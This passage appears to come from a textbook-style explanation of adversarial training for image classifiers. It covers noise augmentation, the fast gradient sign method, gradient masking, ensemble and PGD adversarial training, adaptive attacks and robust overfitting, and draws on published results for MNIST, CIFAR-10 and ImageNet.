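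The attack still succeeded on every example against all four networks trained with the penalty, which only modestly increased the distortion an attacker needs. Robust accuracy is also hard to infer from average distortion, because a few images that need a large change can raise the average even if many need almost none. The averages probably also overstate the distance to the nearest adversarial example, because the same value of c was used for all images. If c is low enough to fool the network on the most difficult images, the search changes easy images more than necessary.

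Gu and Rigazio tested only the L-BFGS attack. The survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) describes the robustness they found as reasonable, but notes that researchers have since introduced many stronger attacks. Goodfellow and colleagues counted the work among the first steps towards resistant models, but noted that no model had yet resisted adversarial examples while keeping state-of-the-art accuracy on clean inputs.

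### Why noise seldom finds the worst direction

Noise flattens a network around its training images, but it protects inefficiently against deliberate changes. In the earlier linear model for CIFAR-10, the attacker shifted the score about 55 times as far as a typical random change did. In a linear model for MNIST with 784 weights, all equal to w, an attacker who changes each pixel by 0.25 shifts the score by 784 × 0.25 = 196 times w. Changing each pixel by the same amount in a random direction typically shifts it by √784 × 0.25 = 7 times w, so the ratio is 28. In both models, the ratio equals the square root of the number of pixel values, so the attacker's advantage grows with the size of the image.

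Drawing more noise patterns does not help much, because fewer than one in ten billion would reach even a quarter of the attacker's shift. About half of the patterns move the score in the harmless direction, and Goodfellow and colleagues point out that noise often lowers the loss instead of producing a harder example. A control network that they trained on random noise remained highly vulnerable to their attack.

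The Jacobian penalty leads to the same conclusion. On an MNIST image, noise with σ = 0.1 has an l2 length of about 2.8, but it typically shifts a linear model's score only as much as a worst-case change of length 0.1. A developer who sees the model classify such noisy images correctly might expect it to withstand any change up to length 2.8, but the real safe distance could be a small fraction of that.

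Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, give an exact relation for linear models. If the model misclassifies a share μ of the noisy copies of an image, the l2 distance from the image to the nearest error is

−σ Φ⁻¹(μ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With σ = 0.1 and an error rate of 1%, the nearest error is at a distance of about 0.23. For a CIFAR-10 image, the noisy copies themselves are about 5.54 away, more than 20 times further.

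The same formula shows how hard it is to increase the distance by training on noise. Reducing the error rate from one in a hundred to one in a million only doubles the distance, to about 0.48. By then, training would rarely include a noisy copy that the network still misclassifies.

Deep networks are not linear, so the argument needs a further condition. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, proved that the square-root relation still holds, up to constant factors and with high probability, if the boundaries between pairs of classes are flat enough. For an image with d pixel values, a perturbation in a random direction must then be about √d times as long as the smallest adversarial perturbation to change the label. If a boundary curved sharply around the image, much shorter random perturbations could reach it.

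Fawzi and colleagues also considered an attacker limited to searching a random subspace of m dimensions. Their theory predicts that the smallest successful change there is about √(d/m) times the smallest one overall. They measured this ratio for four networks trained on MNIST, CIFAR-10 or ImageNet, using 1,000 images for each. The average was within 10% of the prediction in every case, even when m was only a hundredth of d. In an MNIST image, a search over eight random directions would therefore find an adversarial change about ten times as long as the smallest one, while noise in a single random direction would need to be about 28 times as long.

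These averages do not include a single random direction, for which the theory gives looser bounds and requires much flatter boundaries. *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓₚ and Gaussian noise* (Franceschi, 2018) analysed random noise directly and found the same square-root relation for linear classifiers with randomly chosen weights. Experiments on deep image classifiers agreed with the predicted bounds.

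Ford and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet with Gaussian noise and found that this moderately improved robustness to adversarial attacks. For most test images, the nearest error they could find was roughly as far away as the linear formula predicts. However, learning to classify noisy images was difficult. A CIFAR-10 network trained with σ = 0.15 classified 99.9% of the noisy training images correctly but only 77.5% of the noisy test images. On CIFAR-10, training with noise increased the amount of random noise a network could tolerate more than adversarial training did, but it increased the distance to the nearest error less.

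## Training on one-step adversarial examples

Random noise takes very little computation to generate but rarely causes misclassification, while an L-BFGS search finds changes that do but needs many passes through the network. In 2014, Goodfellow and colleagues introduced the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), an attack that avoids both problems. It needs only one gradient per image, which made adversarial training practical. Networks trained this way resisted FGSM well, but later tests showed that they were much less robust than they seemed.

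### The fast gradient sign method

FGSM starts from the input gradient g, which contains the derivative of the loss with respect to each pixel value. Backpropagation, the algorithm that computes gradients in ordinary training, produces all of g in one forward and one backward pass. For a small change δ, the loss is approximately

ℓ( f(x + δ; θ), y ) ≈ ℓ( f(x; θ), y ) + Σ gᵢδᵢ.

An l-infinity budget lets the attacker choose each δᵢ between −ε and ε independently of the others. The sum is therefore largest when every δᵢ has size ε and the same sign as gᵢ, which gives the adversarial example

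x + ε sign(g).

If the approximation holds, this raises the loss by ε‖g‖₁, where the l1 norm ‖g‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the derivatives. The attack uses only the signs of the derivatives, so a pixel with a tiny derivative changes as much as one with a large derivative.

On MNIST, Goodfellow and colleagues used a budget of 0.25 because the pixels are nearly all black or white and people can still read the altered digits. Their main network was a maxout network, in which each unit outputs the largest of several weighted sums. It misclassified 89.4% of the FGSM examples, with an average confidence of 97.6%. They took this simple attack's success as evidence that networks behave almost linearly near the data.

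For training, they combined the loss on the original image with the loss on its adversarial copy:

α ℓ( f(x; θ), y ) + (1 − α) ℓ( f(x + ε sign(g); θ), y ).

They set α to 0.5 in every experiment and did not try to tune it.

### The exact case of logistic regression

For logistic regression, a linear classifier with two classes, FGSM finds the worst permitted change exactly. Let the label y be 1 or −1 and the score be wᵀx + b. The margin m = y(wᵀx + b) is positive when the prediction is correct, and the loss is ζ(−m), where ζ(z) = log(1 + eᶻ).

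The input gradient is −yw multiplied by a positive number, so FGSM changes the image by −εy sign(w). The new margin is

y( wᵀ(x − εy sign(w)) + b ) = m − εy² wᵀsign(w) = m − ε‖w‖₁,

because y² = 1 and each weight times its own sign is its absolute value. No other change within the budget lowers the margin further, if we ignore the limits on pixel values. Training on FGSM examples alone therefore minimises the average of

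ζ( ε‖w‖₁ − m ).

The formula printed in the paper also multiplies ε‖w‖₁ by y, which is correct only for images with the label 1.

The norm ‖w‖₁ is also the Lipschitz constant of the score with respect to the l-infinity norm on the input. For a linear model, adversarial training therefore penalises steepness directly, so this form of data augmentation and a smoothness penalty are equivalent. A deep network has no such formula because its input gradient changes from point to point.

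The penalty differs from l1 weight decay, which adds a multiple of ‖w‖₁ to the loss regardless of the margins. If ε‖w‖₁ is 2, the attack raises the loss from 0.31 to 1.31 for an image with a margin of 1, but by only about 0.0003 for an image with a margin of 10. The penalty therefore almost disappears once the model classifies an image with a large margin. If the model is too simple to reach large margins, the penalty persists and makes the model fit the data even worse.

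Goodfellow and colleagues saw a similar difference in their maxout networks. Adversarial training worked well with ε = 0.25, but l1 weight decay on the first layer with a coefficient of only 0.0025 left training error above 5%. Smaller coefficients let the network train but did not improve its test error.

### Results on MNIST

The comparison with random noise shows how much the direction of the change matters. All the networks in the table were tested on FGSM examples with a budget of 0.25.

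| Training of the maxout network | Error on FGSM examples |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89.4% |
| Random noise of −0.25 or +0.25 per pixel | 86.2% |
| Uniform noise between −0.25 and +0.25 | 90.4% |
| FGSM examples | 17.9% |

The noise in the second row changes each pixel by the same amount as FGSM and differs only in the signs, yet it barely helped. This agrees with the earlier argument that random changes mostly cancel in high dimensions.

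Clean error also fell. In a network with 240 units per layer, adversarial training reduced it from 0.94% to 0.84%, or about ten fewer mistakes on the 10,000 test images. In a larger network with 1,600 units per layer, it was 1.14% without adversarial training and averaged 0.782% over five runs with it. However, Goodfellow and colleagues also began to choose the length of training by the error on adversarial validation images, which may account for part of the larger network's improvement.

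The reduction to 17.9% applies only to the attack used in training. When the network misclassified an FGSM example, its average confidence was still 81.4%. FGSM examples made against the ordinary network fooled the adversarially trained one 19.6% of the time, slightly more often than examples made from its own gradients. An attacker who knows the network's weights should do better than one who does not, so this was an early sign that FGSM overstated the network's robustness.

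### One-step training on ImageNet

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, applied the method to Inception v3, a large image classifier, on the ImageNet photographs. For most experiments they replaced FGSM with a step towards the label that the network considered least likely:

x − ε sign( ∇ₓ ℓ( f(x; θ), y_LL ) ),

where y_LL is the least likely label and ∇ₓ denotes the input gradient.

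Kurakin and colleagues trained on batches of 32 images, half of them adversarial, and gave each adversarial image 0.3 times the weight of a clean one in the loss. They drew a new perturbation limit ε, up to 16/255, for each adversarial image because networks trained with a fixed ε resisted only that value. They also found it important to mix clean and adversarial images in every batch when using batch normalization, which rescales a layer's outputs using statistics from the batch.

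The network was tested against one-step and multi-step attacks. The multi-step attacks changed each pixel value by 1/255 at a time, recomputed the gradient after each step and kept the total change within the budget. With a budget of 16/255, they took 20 steps.

| Test images | Accuracy, ordinary training | Accuracy, one-step adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 78.4% | 77.6% |
| One step to least likely label, 2/255 | 30.8% | 73.5% |
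| One step to least likely label, 16/255 | 29.5% | 73.9% |
| Multi-step to least likely label, 2/255 | 23.3% | 29.1% |
| Multi-step to least likely label, 16/255 | 0.7% | 1.5% |
| Multi-step away from true label, 16/255 | 25.9% | 23.2% |

Adversarial training produced large gains against one-step attacks at every budget and lowered clean accuracy by less than one percentage point. Against multi-step attacks, the gains were small or absent. At 16/255, the adversarially trained network did slightly worse than the ordinary one against the attack that moved away from the true label.

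Adversarial training slightly lowered clean accuracy on ImageNet but raised it on MNIST. Kurakin and colleagues suggest that it acts as a regulariser, which helps a network that overfits a small dataset but not one that already has trouble fitting ImageNet. The clean accuracy of a deeper version of Inception v3 fell only from 78.7% to 78.1%.

When the comparison was repeated with noise, an ordinary network had an accuracy of 36.7% on FGSM images at 16/255 after 90,000 training steps, while networks trained on two kinds of random noise reached only 32.7% and 31.8%.

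As a remedy, the researchers tried training on multi-step examples, but this required much more computation, lowered clean accuracy and brought no robustness. They were less worried about black-box attackers, who have to build adversarial examples on a different network and rely on them also fooling the target. Among the FGSM examples that fooled one ordinary network, 47% to 59% also fooled another, compared with 9% to 15% for the multi-step attack that targets the least likely label.

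This reassurance did not hold for attackers who train a defended network of their own. In *Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding*, Na, Ko and Mukhopadhyay (2017) attacked a CIFAR-10 network trained with Kurakin and colleagues' method, using multi-step examples with a budget of 16/255. The network correctly classified 55.8% of the examples generated on an ordinary network, but only 28.5% of those generated on a second network trained with the same defence from different starting weights.

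### Label leaking

When Kurakin and colleagues used FGSM for both training and testing, the attack implausibly appeared to make images easier to classify. The network classified 76.6% of clean images correctly, but 86.2% of FGSM images at 2/255 and 88.7% at 8/255.

A network trained on many FGSM examples can learn to infer the true label from the perturbation, an effect that "Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale" calls label leaking. This can happen because FGSM uses the true label to compute the gradient, and its single step changes the image in a simple, predictable way that the network can learn to recognise. The paper counts a label as leaked if the network correctly classifies an adversarial example made with the true label but misclassifies the corresponding example made without it.

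In their experiments, the effect disappeared when they used the least likely label or a multi-step attack, whose changes are more varied. They advised against evaluating defences with one-step attacks that use the true label, and suggested using the network's predicted label instead. They also re-examined the MNIST network from 2014 and found that it leaked up to 79 labels on the 10,000 test images. Nobody had noticed because the attack caused far more errors than the leaked labels prevented.

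Generating adversarial training examples without using the true label does not always prevent the problem. Na and colleagues trained a 110-layer CIFAR-10 network on adversarial examples made only by single steps towards the least likely label. It correctly classified 92.3% of clean images and 95.2% of FGSM images at 16/255, but a multi-step attack limited to 4/255 reduced its accuracy to 9.2%.

They traced this to the input gradient. A one-step attack relies on the loss continuing to rise in the direction given by the gradient at the clean image. In networks trained on one-step examples, the gradients at the clean image and a short distance along the FGSM direction were slightly negatively correlated. Continuing in the original direction could therefore lower the loss. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) describes the same behaviour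 in more recent networks, where some one-step examples have a lower loss than the images they came from.

### How one-step training masks gradients

*Ensemble Adversarial Training* (Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues, 2017) explained why a network can have a low loss on one-step examples without being robust. The training loss is low if no change within the budget causes a high loss, which is what the developer wants. It is also low if harmful changes still exist but the gradient at the clean image no longer points towards them.

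In an example with a single input, a training point lies at 0.50 and the perturbation budget is 0.10. Under ordinary training, the loss is 0.1 at 0.50, rises steadily to 3 as the input falls to 0.40, and is only 0.05 at 0.60. The gradient at 0.50 points left, so FGSM moves the input to 0.40, where the loss is 3.

Training on this example may lower the loss at 0.40, which makes the model more robust. The weights may instead change so that the loss has a narrow ripple around 0.50 and increases to the right at that point. FGSM then moves the input to 0.60, where the loss was already low. The loss at 0.40 is still 3, but FGSM no longer produces an example there, so training does not lower it.

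Gradient descent probably produces such a ripple because weights with a misleading gradient give a low loss and so receive little further correction. It does not search for the ripple. As Goodfellow and colleagues noted, the derivative of the sign function is zero or undefined everywhere, so training cannot account for how a change in the weights will alter the attack.

Tramèr and colleagues looked for this effect in the Inception v3 network that Kurakin and colleagues had trained. The one-step attack reached on average 19% of the loss that a multi-step attack could reach on an ordinary Inception v3, but only 7% on the adversarially trained network. The average length of the input gradient rose from 0.10 to 0.17, so the attack did not weaken simply because the loss surface had become flat.

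If a network's gradient is misleading, an attacker can use another network's gradient instead. In the single-input example, a second model without the ripple would still have a gradient that points towards 0.40. With a budget of 16/256, one-step examples made from the adversarially trained network's own gradients fooled it 26.6% of the time, while examples made from an ordinary Inception v4 fooled it 36.3% of the time. The ordinary Inception v3 was, as usual, more vulnerable to examples made from its own gradients, with an error rate of 69.6%, compared with 43.8% for examples made from Inception v4.

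The attacker can also take a small random step before computing the gradient:

x′ = x + α sign(z), followed by x′ + (ε − α) sign( ∇ₓ′ ℓ( f(x′; θ), y ) ),

where z is random noise and α is smaller than ε. With α = 0.05, the random step in the single-input example moves the input to 0.45 half the time. The slope there points left, and the remaining 0.05 takes the input to 0.40. In a photograph with hundreds of thousands of pixel values, the random step seldom does much harm itself, but it can move the image out of the region where the gradient is misleading.

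When the random step used half of the budget, the error of the adversarially trained Inception v3 rose from 26.6% to 64.8%. Two ordinary gradient steps raised it only to 58.3%, so a random first step helped the attacker more than a first step along the network's own gradient. The random step raised the ordinary network's error by less, from 69.6% to 80.0%.

Adding the random step to training did not solve the problem. On MNIST, Tramèr and colleagues trained a network that classified more than 90% of these randomised one-step examples correctly, but its accuracy fell to 18.0% under 20 steps of projected gradient descent (PGD), a multi-step attack with a random start.

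### Ensemble adversarial training

Tramèr and colleagues proposed ensemble adversarial training, in which each batch uses one-step examples computed from the gradient of either the current network or one of several ordinary networks whose weights stay fixed. Training can distort the current network's gradient, but this does not weaken the examples from the fixed networks.

They tested this with two or three fixed networks. The last column of the table gives the error under the most successful of 20 attacks transferred from networks not used in training. The budget was again 16/256.

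| Network and training | Clean error | Own one-step attack | Worst transferred attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3, ordinary | 22.0% | 69.6% | 51.2% |
| Inception v3, one-step | 22.0% | 26.6% | 40.8% |
| Inception v3, ensemble with two fixed networks | 23.6% | 30.0% | 34.0% |
| Inception v3, ensemble with three fixed networks | 24.2% | 43.3% | 33.4% |
| Inception ResNet v2, ordinary | 19.6% | 50.7% | 44.4% |
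| Inception ResNet v2, one-step | 19.8% | 21.4% | 34.5% |
| Inception ResNet v2, ensemble with two fixed networks | 20.2% | 26.0% | 27.0% |

Compared with one-step training, ensemble training reduced the error under transferred attacks by about seven percentage points but slightly reduced clean accuracy. The third fixed network added little, which suggests that the benefit came mainly from separating the examples from the network being trained, not from their variety. Gradient masking also decreased. The one-step attack reached 13% and 18% of the best loss on the two ensemble-trained Inception v3 networks, compared with 7% after one-step training.

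The Inception ResNet v2 network came first among 70 submissions in the first round of a 2017 competition on adversarial examples, with an average accuracy of 95.3% under attack. The organisers had chosen an easy subset of ImageNet, on which the network's clean accuracy was 97.9%.

The defence targeted only black-box attackers. Tramèr and colleagues reported that white-box attacks with several steps or a random first step worked about as well as before. In *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018) measured white-box accuracy on ImageNet at 1.3% for ensemble training and 0.7% for ordinary training.

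Its black-box robustness did not last either. Tramèr and colleagues had proved a bound on the error under future transferred attacks, but only for attacks that are not much stronger on average than those used in training. Stronger ones soon appeared:

- *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum* (2017) describes a multi-step attack that carries over part of each step's direction to the next. It fooled adversarially trained networks about 60% of the time, using examples built on six other networks, some of them also adversarially trained.
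- Kannan and colleagues built examples on a network that had itself trained on multi-step examples. They reduced the accuracy of an ensemble-trained Inception v3 from 66.6% to 47.1%.
- *Boosting the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks with Global Momentum Initialization* (2022) reports success rates of 91.3%, 90.1% and 86.6% against three ensemble-trained networks. The attack used only ordinary networks to make the examples.

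The 2022 result is particularly damaging because the attacker didn't need access to the defended network or a similar one. Ensemble training had prevented the network from weakening its own training examples, but those examples were still made with a single gradient step.

### The effect of a stronger training attack

Label leaking, gradient masking and the failure against multi-step attacks all occur because a network can reduce its loss on one-step examples by making a single gradient uninformative or by recognising a predictable pattern. Both methods are much less effective against an attack that recomputes the gradient many times.

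Pan and Yao (2026), in *FastAT Benchmark*, trained the same network on CIFAR-10 with more than twenty methods under matched conditions. Plain FGSM training reached a robust accuracy of 37.3% under AutoAttack, compared with 50.5% for PGD training with averaged weights. FGSM training took about 33 minutes and PGD training about 117.

The best one-step method almost closed the gap, with a robust accuracy of 50.1% after about 49 minutes of training. It penalises inconsistent predictions near each image, and this smoothness penalty compensates for much of the weakness of the training attack. Such additions also help prevent catastrophic overfitting, a sudden collapse of robustness during one-step training.

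Multi-step training has its own difficulties. Kannan and colleagues trained Inception v3 on PGD examples from ImageNet, which took about six days on 53 graphics processors. Accuracy against white-box attacks rose only to 3.9%. Training on a stronger attack also does not prove that a model is robust.

Adversarial training also does not protect against kinds of changes that were left out of training. Tramèr and colleagues tested an MNIST network trained on PGD examples and an ordinary network whose input pixels they rounded to 0 or 1. Rounding made the ordinary network about as robust as the PGD-trained one to l-infinity changes of up to 0.3, because only about 6% of MNIST pixels have values between 0.2 and 0.8. Both networks misclassified fewer than 5% of digits that were only rotated by 20 degrees, but their accuracy fell to 65% when a multi-step attack followed the rotation. Flipping five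 random pixels as well reduced their accuracy to below 50%.

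## Training on multi-step adversarial examples

When Kurakin and colleagues trained on multi-step examples from ImageNet, their network gained no robustness. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, had more success on MNIST and CIFAR-10. They trained on examples from projected gradient descent (PGD) and used a much wider network for CIFAR-10. Under one attack, that network classified 45.8% of test images correctly, compared with 3.5% for an ordinarily trained copy.

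### The min-max objective

Mądry and colleagues defined what a robust model should achieve before they chose an attack. They looked for weights that minimise the adversarial training loss. This is a min-max problem because the loss contains a maximum over all permitted changes to the input.

The developer looks for weights that keep the loss low even when an attacker makes the most harmful permitted change to the input. FGSM training has the same objective but estimates that change using a single linear approximation of the loss.

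A low enough worst-case loss would guarantee that no permitted change to an image can alter its predicted label. With cross-entropy, a worst-case loss below log 2 (about 0.69) is low enough, because the correct label then has a probability above one half under every permitted change.

### How PGD searches

PGD starts from a random point x⁰ within the budget of the image and repeats the step

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π( xᵗ + α sign( ∇ₓ ℓ( f(xᵗ; θ), y ) ) ).

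Here α is the step size, and the projection Π returns the nearest point within the budget. Under the l-infinity norm, Π clips each pixel value to its permitted range.

For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues trained with seven steps of 2/255 and a budget of 8/255. Suppose a pixel's original value is 120 and the random start moves it to 125. Two upward steps take it to 129, and the projection returns it to 128, the highest value the budget allows. If the gradient later changes sign, the value can move down, whereas FGSM uses one gradient to set the direction of every pixel's change. The random start serves the same purpose as in Tramèr and colleagues' randomised one-step attack.

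Madry et al. tested how well projected gradient descent (PGD) finds high-loss adversarial examples by attacking several images from 100,000 random starts each. The examples found for each image were about as far apart as random points within the perturbation budget, but their losses were very similar, with no outliers. They conjectured that no attack using only gradients would find examples with much higher loss, so a network that resists PGD should resist all such attacks. They acknowledged that isolated points with much higher loss could still exist.

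To update the weights, the developer can treat the worst example as fixed and compute the gradient of the ordinary loss there, without differentiating through the attack. Danskin's theorem, a classic result in optimisation, shows that this gradient gives a direction that lowers the worst-case loss.

The theorem assumes that the loss is smooth and that the attack finds its true maximum. Networks with max(0, ·) units do not have a smooth loss everywhere, and PGD may stop at a local maximum. Mądry and colleagues argued that training almost never lands exactly on a non-smooth point, and that a local maximum is the true maximum within some smaller region. The second argument gives a weaker guarantee than the theorem, since lowering the loss in one region could raise it in another. In their experiments, however, the loss on PGD examples fell steadily.

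### Network capacity

A robust boundary has to avoid the whole neighbourhood of each image, so it may need a more complicated shape. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018), in *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples*, illustrate this with two classes that lie on concentric circles. If the radii are 1 and 3, a boundary of three straight segments can separate the circles. By their formula, a boundary that also withstands l2 changes of 0.9 needs eight.

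Mądry and colleagues saw a similar effect on MNIST. Their smallest networks could learn to classify clean digits, but under PGD training they gave every image the same label. On CIFAR-10, Mądry's team compared a narrow residual network with one whose layers were mostly ten times as wide. All the attacks in the table are white-box, with a budget of 8/255.

| Network and training | Clean accuracy | FGSM | PGD, 20 steps |
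|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow, ordinary | 92.7% | 27.5% | 0.8% |
| Narrow, FGSM | 87.4% | 90.9% | 0.0% |
| Narrow, PGD | 79.4% | 51.7% | 43.7% |
| Wide, ordinary | 95.2% | 32.7% | 3.5% |
| Wide, FGSM | 90.3% | 95.1% | 0.0% |
| Wide, PGD | 87.3% | 56.1% | 45.8% |

The training attack matters far more than the network's width. Both FGSM-trained networks did better on FGSM images than on clean ones, a sign of label leaking, and failed completely against PGD. With PGD training, widening the network raised clean accuracy by almost eight percentage points but robust accuracy by only about two.

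### Results under different attacks

Mądry and colleagues trained the MNIST network on 40-step PGD examples with a budget of 0.3. They tested it and the wide CIFAR-10 network with several attacks, including one that uses a different loss function, proposed by Carlini and Wagner.

| Attack | MNIST, 0.3 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.8% | 87.3% |
| FGSM | 95.6% | 56.1% |
| PGD, as many steps as in training | 93.2% | 50.0% |
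| Strongest PGD tested | 89.3% | 45.8% |
| Carlini and Wagner's loss | 94.0% | 46.8% |
| PGD examples from a second PGD-trained copy | 95.7% | 64.2% |

The strongest attack on MNIST took 100 steps from each of 20 random starts, and the strongest on CIFAR-10 took 20 steps. Unlike the one-step defences, networks trained on multi-step examples lost only a few percentage points of accuracy when the attacker took more steps than the developer had used in training. Examples made with other networks also reduced accuracy less than examples made with the network's own gradients, as one would expect without gradient masking.

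### Whether this is still augmentation

PGD training is still a form of data augmentation. It remakes the altered copies during training, as developers often do with random crops, but unlike the crops, nobody could prepare PGD copies in advance.

Each update is the same as an ordinary training step on the altered images. Over the course of training, however, the developer is trying to minimise the worst-case loss, while ordinary augmentation minimises the average loss over transformations chosen beforehand. PGD training is therefore both a form of augmentation and an approximate method of robust optimisation. Mądry and colleagues also replaced the clean images with adversarial ones, whereas Goodfellow and colleagues had trained on both.

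### Why the inner attack gives no guarantee

An attack cannot certify that an image is safe, because it provides only a lower bound on the worst-case loss and a certificate requires an upper bound. Suppose PGD reaches a loss of 0.3 on a CIFAR-10 image whose worst-case loss is 3. The image seems safe because 0.3 is below the 0.69 threshold, but the worst-case perturbation lowers the correct label's probability to about 5%. The other nine labels share the remaining 95%, so at least one of them must be more probable than the correct label.

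The same problem affects testing. On MNIST, accuracy was 93.2% under one run of 40 steps, 91.8% under one run of 100 steps, and 89.3% under 20 runs of 100 steps. A better search could lower it further. As Brau and colleagues note, developers can measure the robustness gained from adversarial training only with known attacks. Even solving the inner problem exactly for every training image would not prove that the model is robust on a new image.

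### Adaptive attacks and AutoAttack

An adaptive attack is designed for a particular defence. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) built such attacks against nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a major machine-learning conference, in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*. If a defence contained a step without a useful gradient, they ran the step normally but used a smooth approximation of it to compute gradients. For random defences, they averaged the gradient over many random draws.

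"Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security" examined nine defences and found that seven relied on obfuscated gradients, a form of gradient masking that results from the defence's design. The paper's attacks defeated six of the seven completely and one partially. Four of the seven were tested on CIFAR-10 with a perturbation budget of 0.031, and their accuracy fell to between 0% and 9% without added adversarial training. The PGD-trained network kept 47% accuracy at the same budget, which supported Mądry and colleagues' claims. The cascade method of Na and colleagues, which trains on one-step examples and on multi-step examples from another network, kept 15% at about half that budget.

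Athalye and colleagues also listed five warning signs of obfuscated gradients, such as one-step attacks beating multi-step ones, or random search finding adversarial examples that gradient-based attacks miss. They found no sign of the problem in PGD training. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell disagreed, reporting that it failed one of the five checks. They also attacked the released MNIST network without gradients, by moving each test image towards every other test image as far as the budget allowed. This reduced accuracy to 90.6%, below the 91.8% that Mądry and colleagues reported for a single 100-step PGD run.

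The result weakens the idea that PGD is nearly the best possible attack on that network, but most of the measured robustness remains. Even passing all five checks would not have ruled out gradient obfuscation. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) argues that the checks miss some cases.

Developers soon began to test their defences with adaptive attacks, but often incompletely. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) defeated thirteen published defences whose developers had attempted such tests. No single strategy would have worked against all thirteen, and the researchers concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated.

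*Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced AutoAttack. It combines two versions of PGD that need no manual tuning with FAB, which looks for the smallest change that fools the model, and Square Attack, which uses no gradients. Because the settings are fixed, a developer cannot overstate robustness by tuning the attack badly. PGD training has held up well under this test, and Pan and Yao measured 50.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10 in 2026.

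### The cost of the inner attack

Each PGD step requires a forward and a backward pass through the network, so training with seven steps takes about eight of these pairs of passes per image instead of one, and training with 40 steps takes about 41. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) notes that the relative increase in compute is greater if the robust model also has to be larger. In the CIFAR-10 experiments, making the layers ten times as wide multiplied the number of weights in most of them by about 100.

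*Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* (Rice, Wong and Kolter, 2020) describes two ways to save computation: taking fewer attack steps, as the one-step methods in Pan and Yao's comparison do, and reducing the computation needed for each gradient. Scale was also less of a barrier than the early ImageNet experiments suggested. By 2019, researchers had released ImageNet models with a robust accuracy of about 37% at 4/255, a much smaller perturbation budget than Kurakin and colleagues' 16/255.

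### Other norms and larger budgets

The MNIST network's accuracy dropped sharply at budgets slightly above the 0.3 used in training. At 0.5, Khoury and Hadfield-Menell reduced the PGD-trained network's accuracy to zero. This last result shows little, because an attacker with a budget of 0.5 can turn every digit into the same uniform grey image.

Mądry and colleagues reported that their defence had good accuracy on MNIST under l2 changes as large as 4.5. However, Khoury and Hadfield-Menell cite later tests by Schott and colleagues, in which l2 attacks reduced the same defence's accuracy to 35% and l0 attacks, which limit only the number of pixels changed, reduced it to 0%. An l2 limit of 4.5 allows 20 pixels to change from black to white, which never happens in training with an l-infinity limit of 0.3.

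The network's weights suggest why PGD may have missed these examples. Mądry and colleagues found that the first layer used only three of its 32 filters, each with a single non-zero weight. These filters set pixel values below a threshold to zero, which removes small changes to dark pixels. They also make the gradient zero for those pixels, so it would not direct a gradient attack toward larger changes that could cross the threshold.

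Schott and colleagues described the defence as overfitted to the l-infinity norm. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell replied that it did what its developers had trained it to do, and proved that the best boundary for one norm can be poor for another. In their example, two classes lie on concentric spheres. If the spheres have radii of 1 and 3, the best l2 boundary is a distance of 1 from each. In 784 dimensions, the best l-infinity boundary comes within an l2 distance of about 0.1 of the inner sphere, by their formula.

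This proof rules out a boundary that is optimal for both norms, but not one that is reasonably robust to both. Researchers have since extended PGD training to cover several norms at once.

### Robust overfitting

Rice and colleagues found that the robust accuracy of adversarially trained networks on test images peaked soon after the first reduction in the learning rate and then declined, even as the networks kept improving on adversarial training images. They call this robust overfitting. Ordinary networks, by contrast, usually keep improving on test images as training continues, or at least do not get much worse.

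| Dataset | l-infinity budget | Best robust accuracy | At the end of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers) | 8/255 | 61.0% | 54.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 56.8% | 48.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 28.1% | 21.4% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 37.3% | 14.5% |

The simplest remedy is to stop training early. Choosing the stopping point by test accuracy would give the developer an unfair advantage, so Rice and colleagues chose it using 1,000 CIFAR-10 training images they had set aside. A smaller network stopped this way reached 53.1% test accuracy, almost the same as its peak of 53.3%.

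With early stopping, plain PGD training matched the reported robustness of TRADES, a later method that penalises changes in the prediction. Part of the apparent progress in earlier comparisons of training methods therefore came from when developers stopped training.

Other common remedies for overfitting, used on their own, did worse than early stopping. At the end of training, robust accuracy was 44.8% with tuned weight decay and 51.2% with cutout, a form of augmentation that masks part of each image. Larger networks had higher robust accuracy but still overfitted. Only extra images, combined with early stopping, clearly improved on early stopping alone.

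### The need for more data

The benefit of extra images agrees with an earlier result by Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*. Their PGD-trained CIFAR-10 network almost perfectly classified adversarial versions of its training images but had a robust accuracy of only 47% on test images. The network was large enough and the attack strong enough to produce robustness on the training images, but that robustness did not fully carry over to new ones.

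They proved that such a gap can be unavoidable. In their model, images from one class are noisy copies of a vector θ*, and images from the other are noisy copies of −θ*. Suppose each image has 10,000 values, each entry of θ* is 1 or −1, and the noise has a standard deviation of 5. A linear classifier can use one labelled training image as its weights. The score of a new image from the positive class then averages about 10,000 and varies by about 2,600, so the classifier is almost never wrong.

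An attacker with an l-infinity budget of ε can lower this score by ε‖w‖₁, as in logistic regression. The weights contain the noise of the training image, which raises ‖w‖₁ to about 40,700. With ε = 0.25, the attacker can lower the score by about 10,200 and change the label of roughly half of all images. Averaging four training images removes much of the noise, so the attacker can lower the score by only about 5,400 and change the label of fewer than one image in a thousand.

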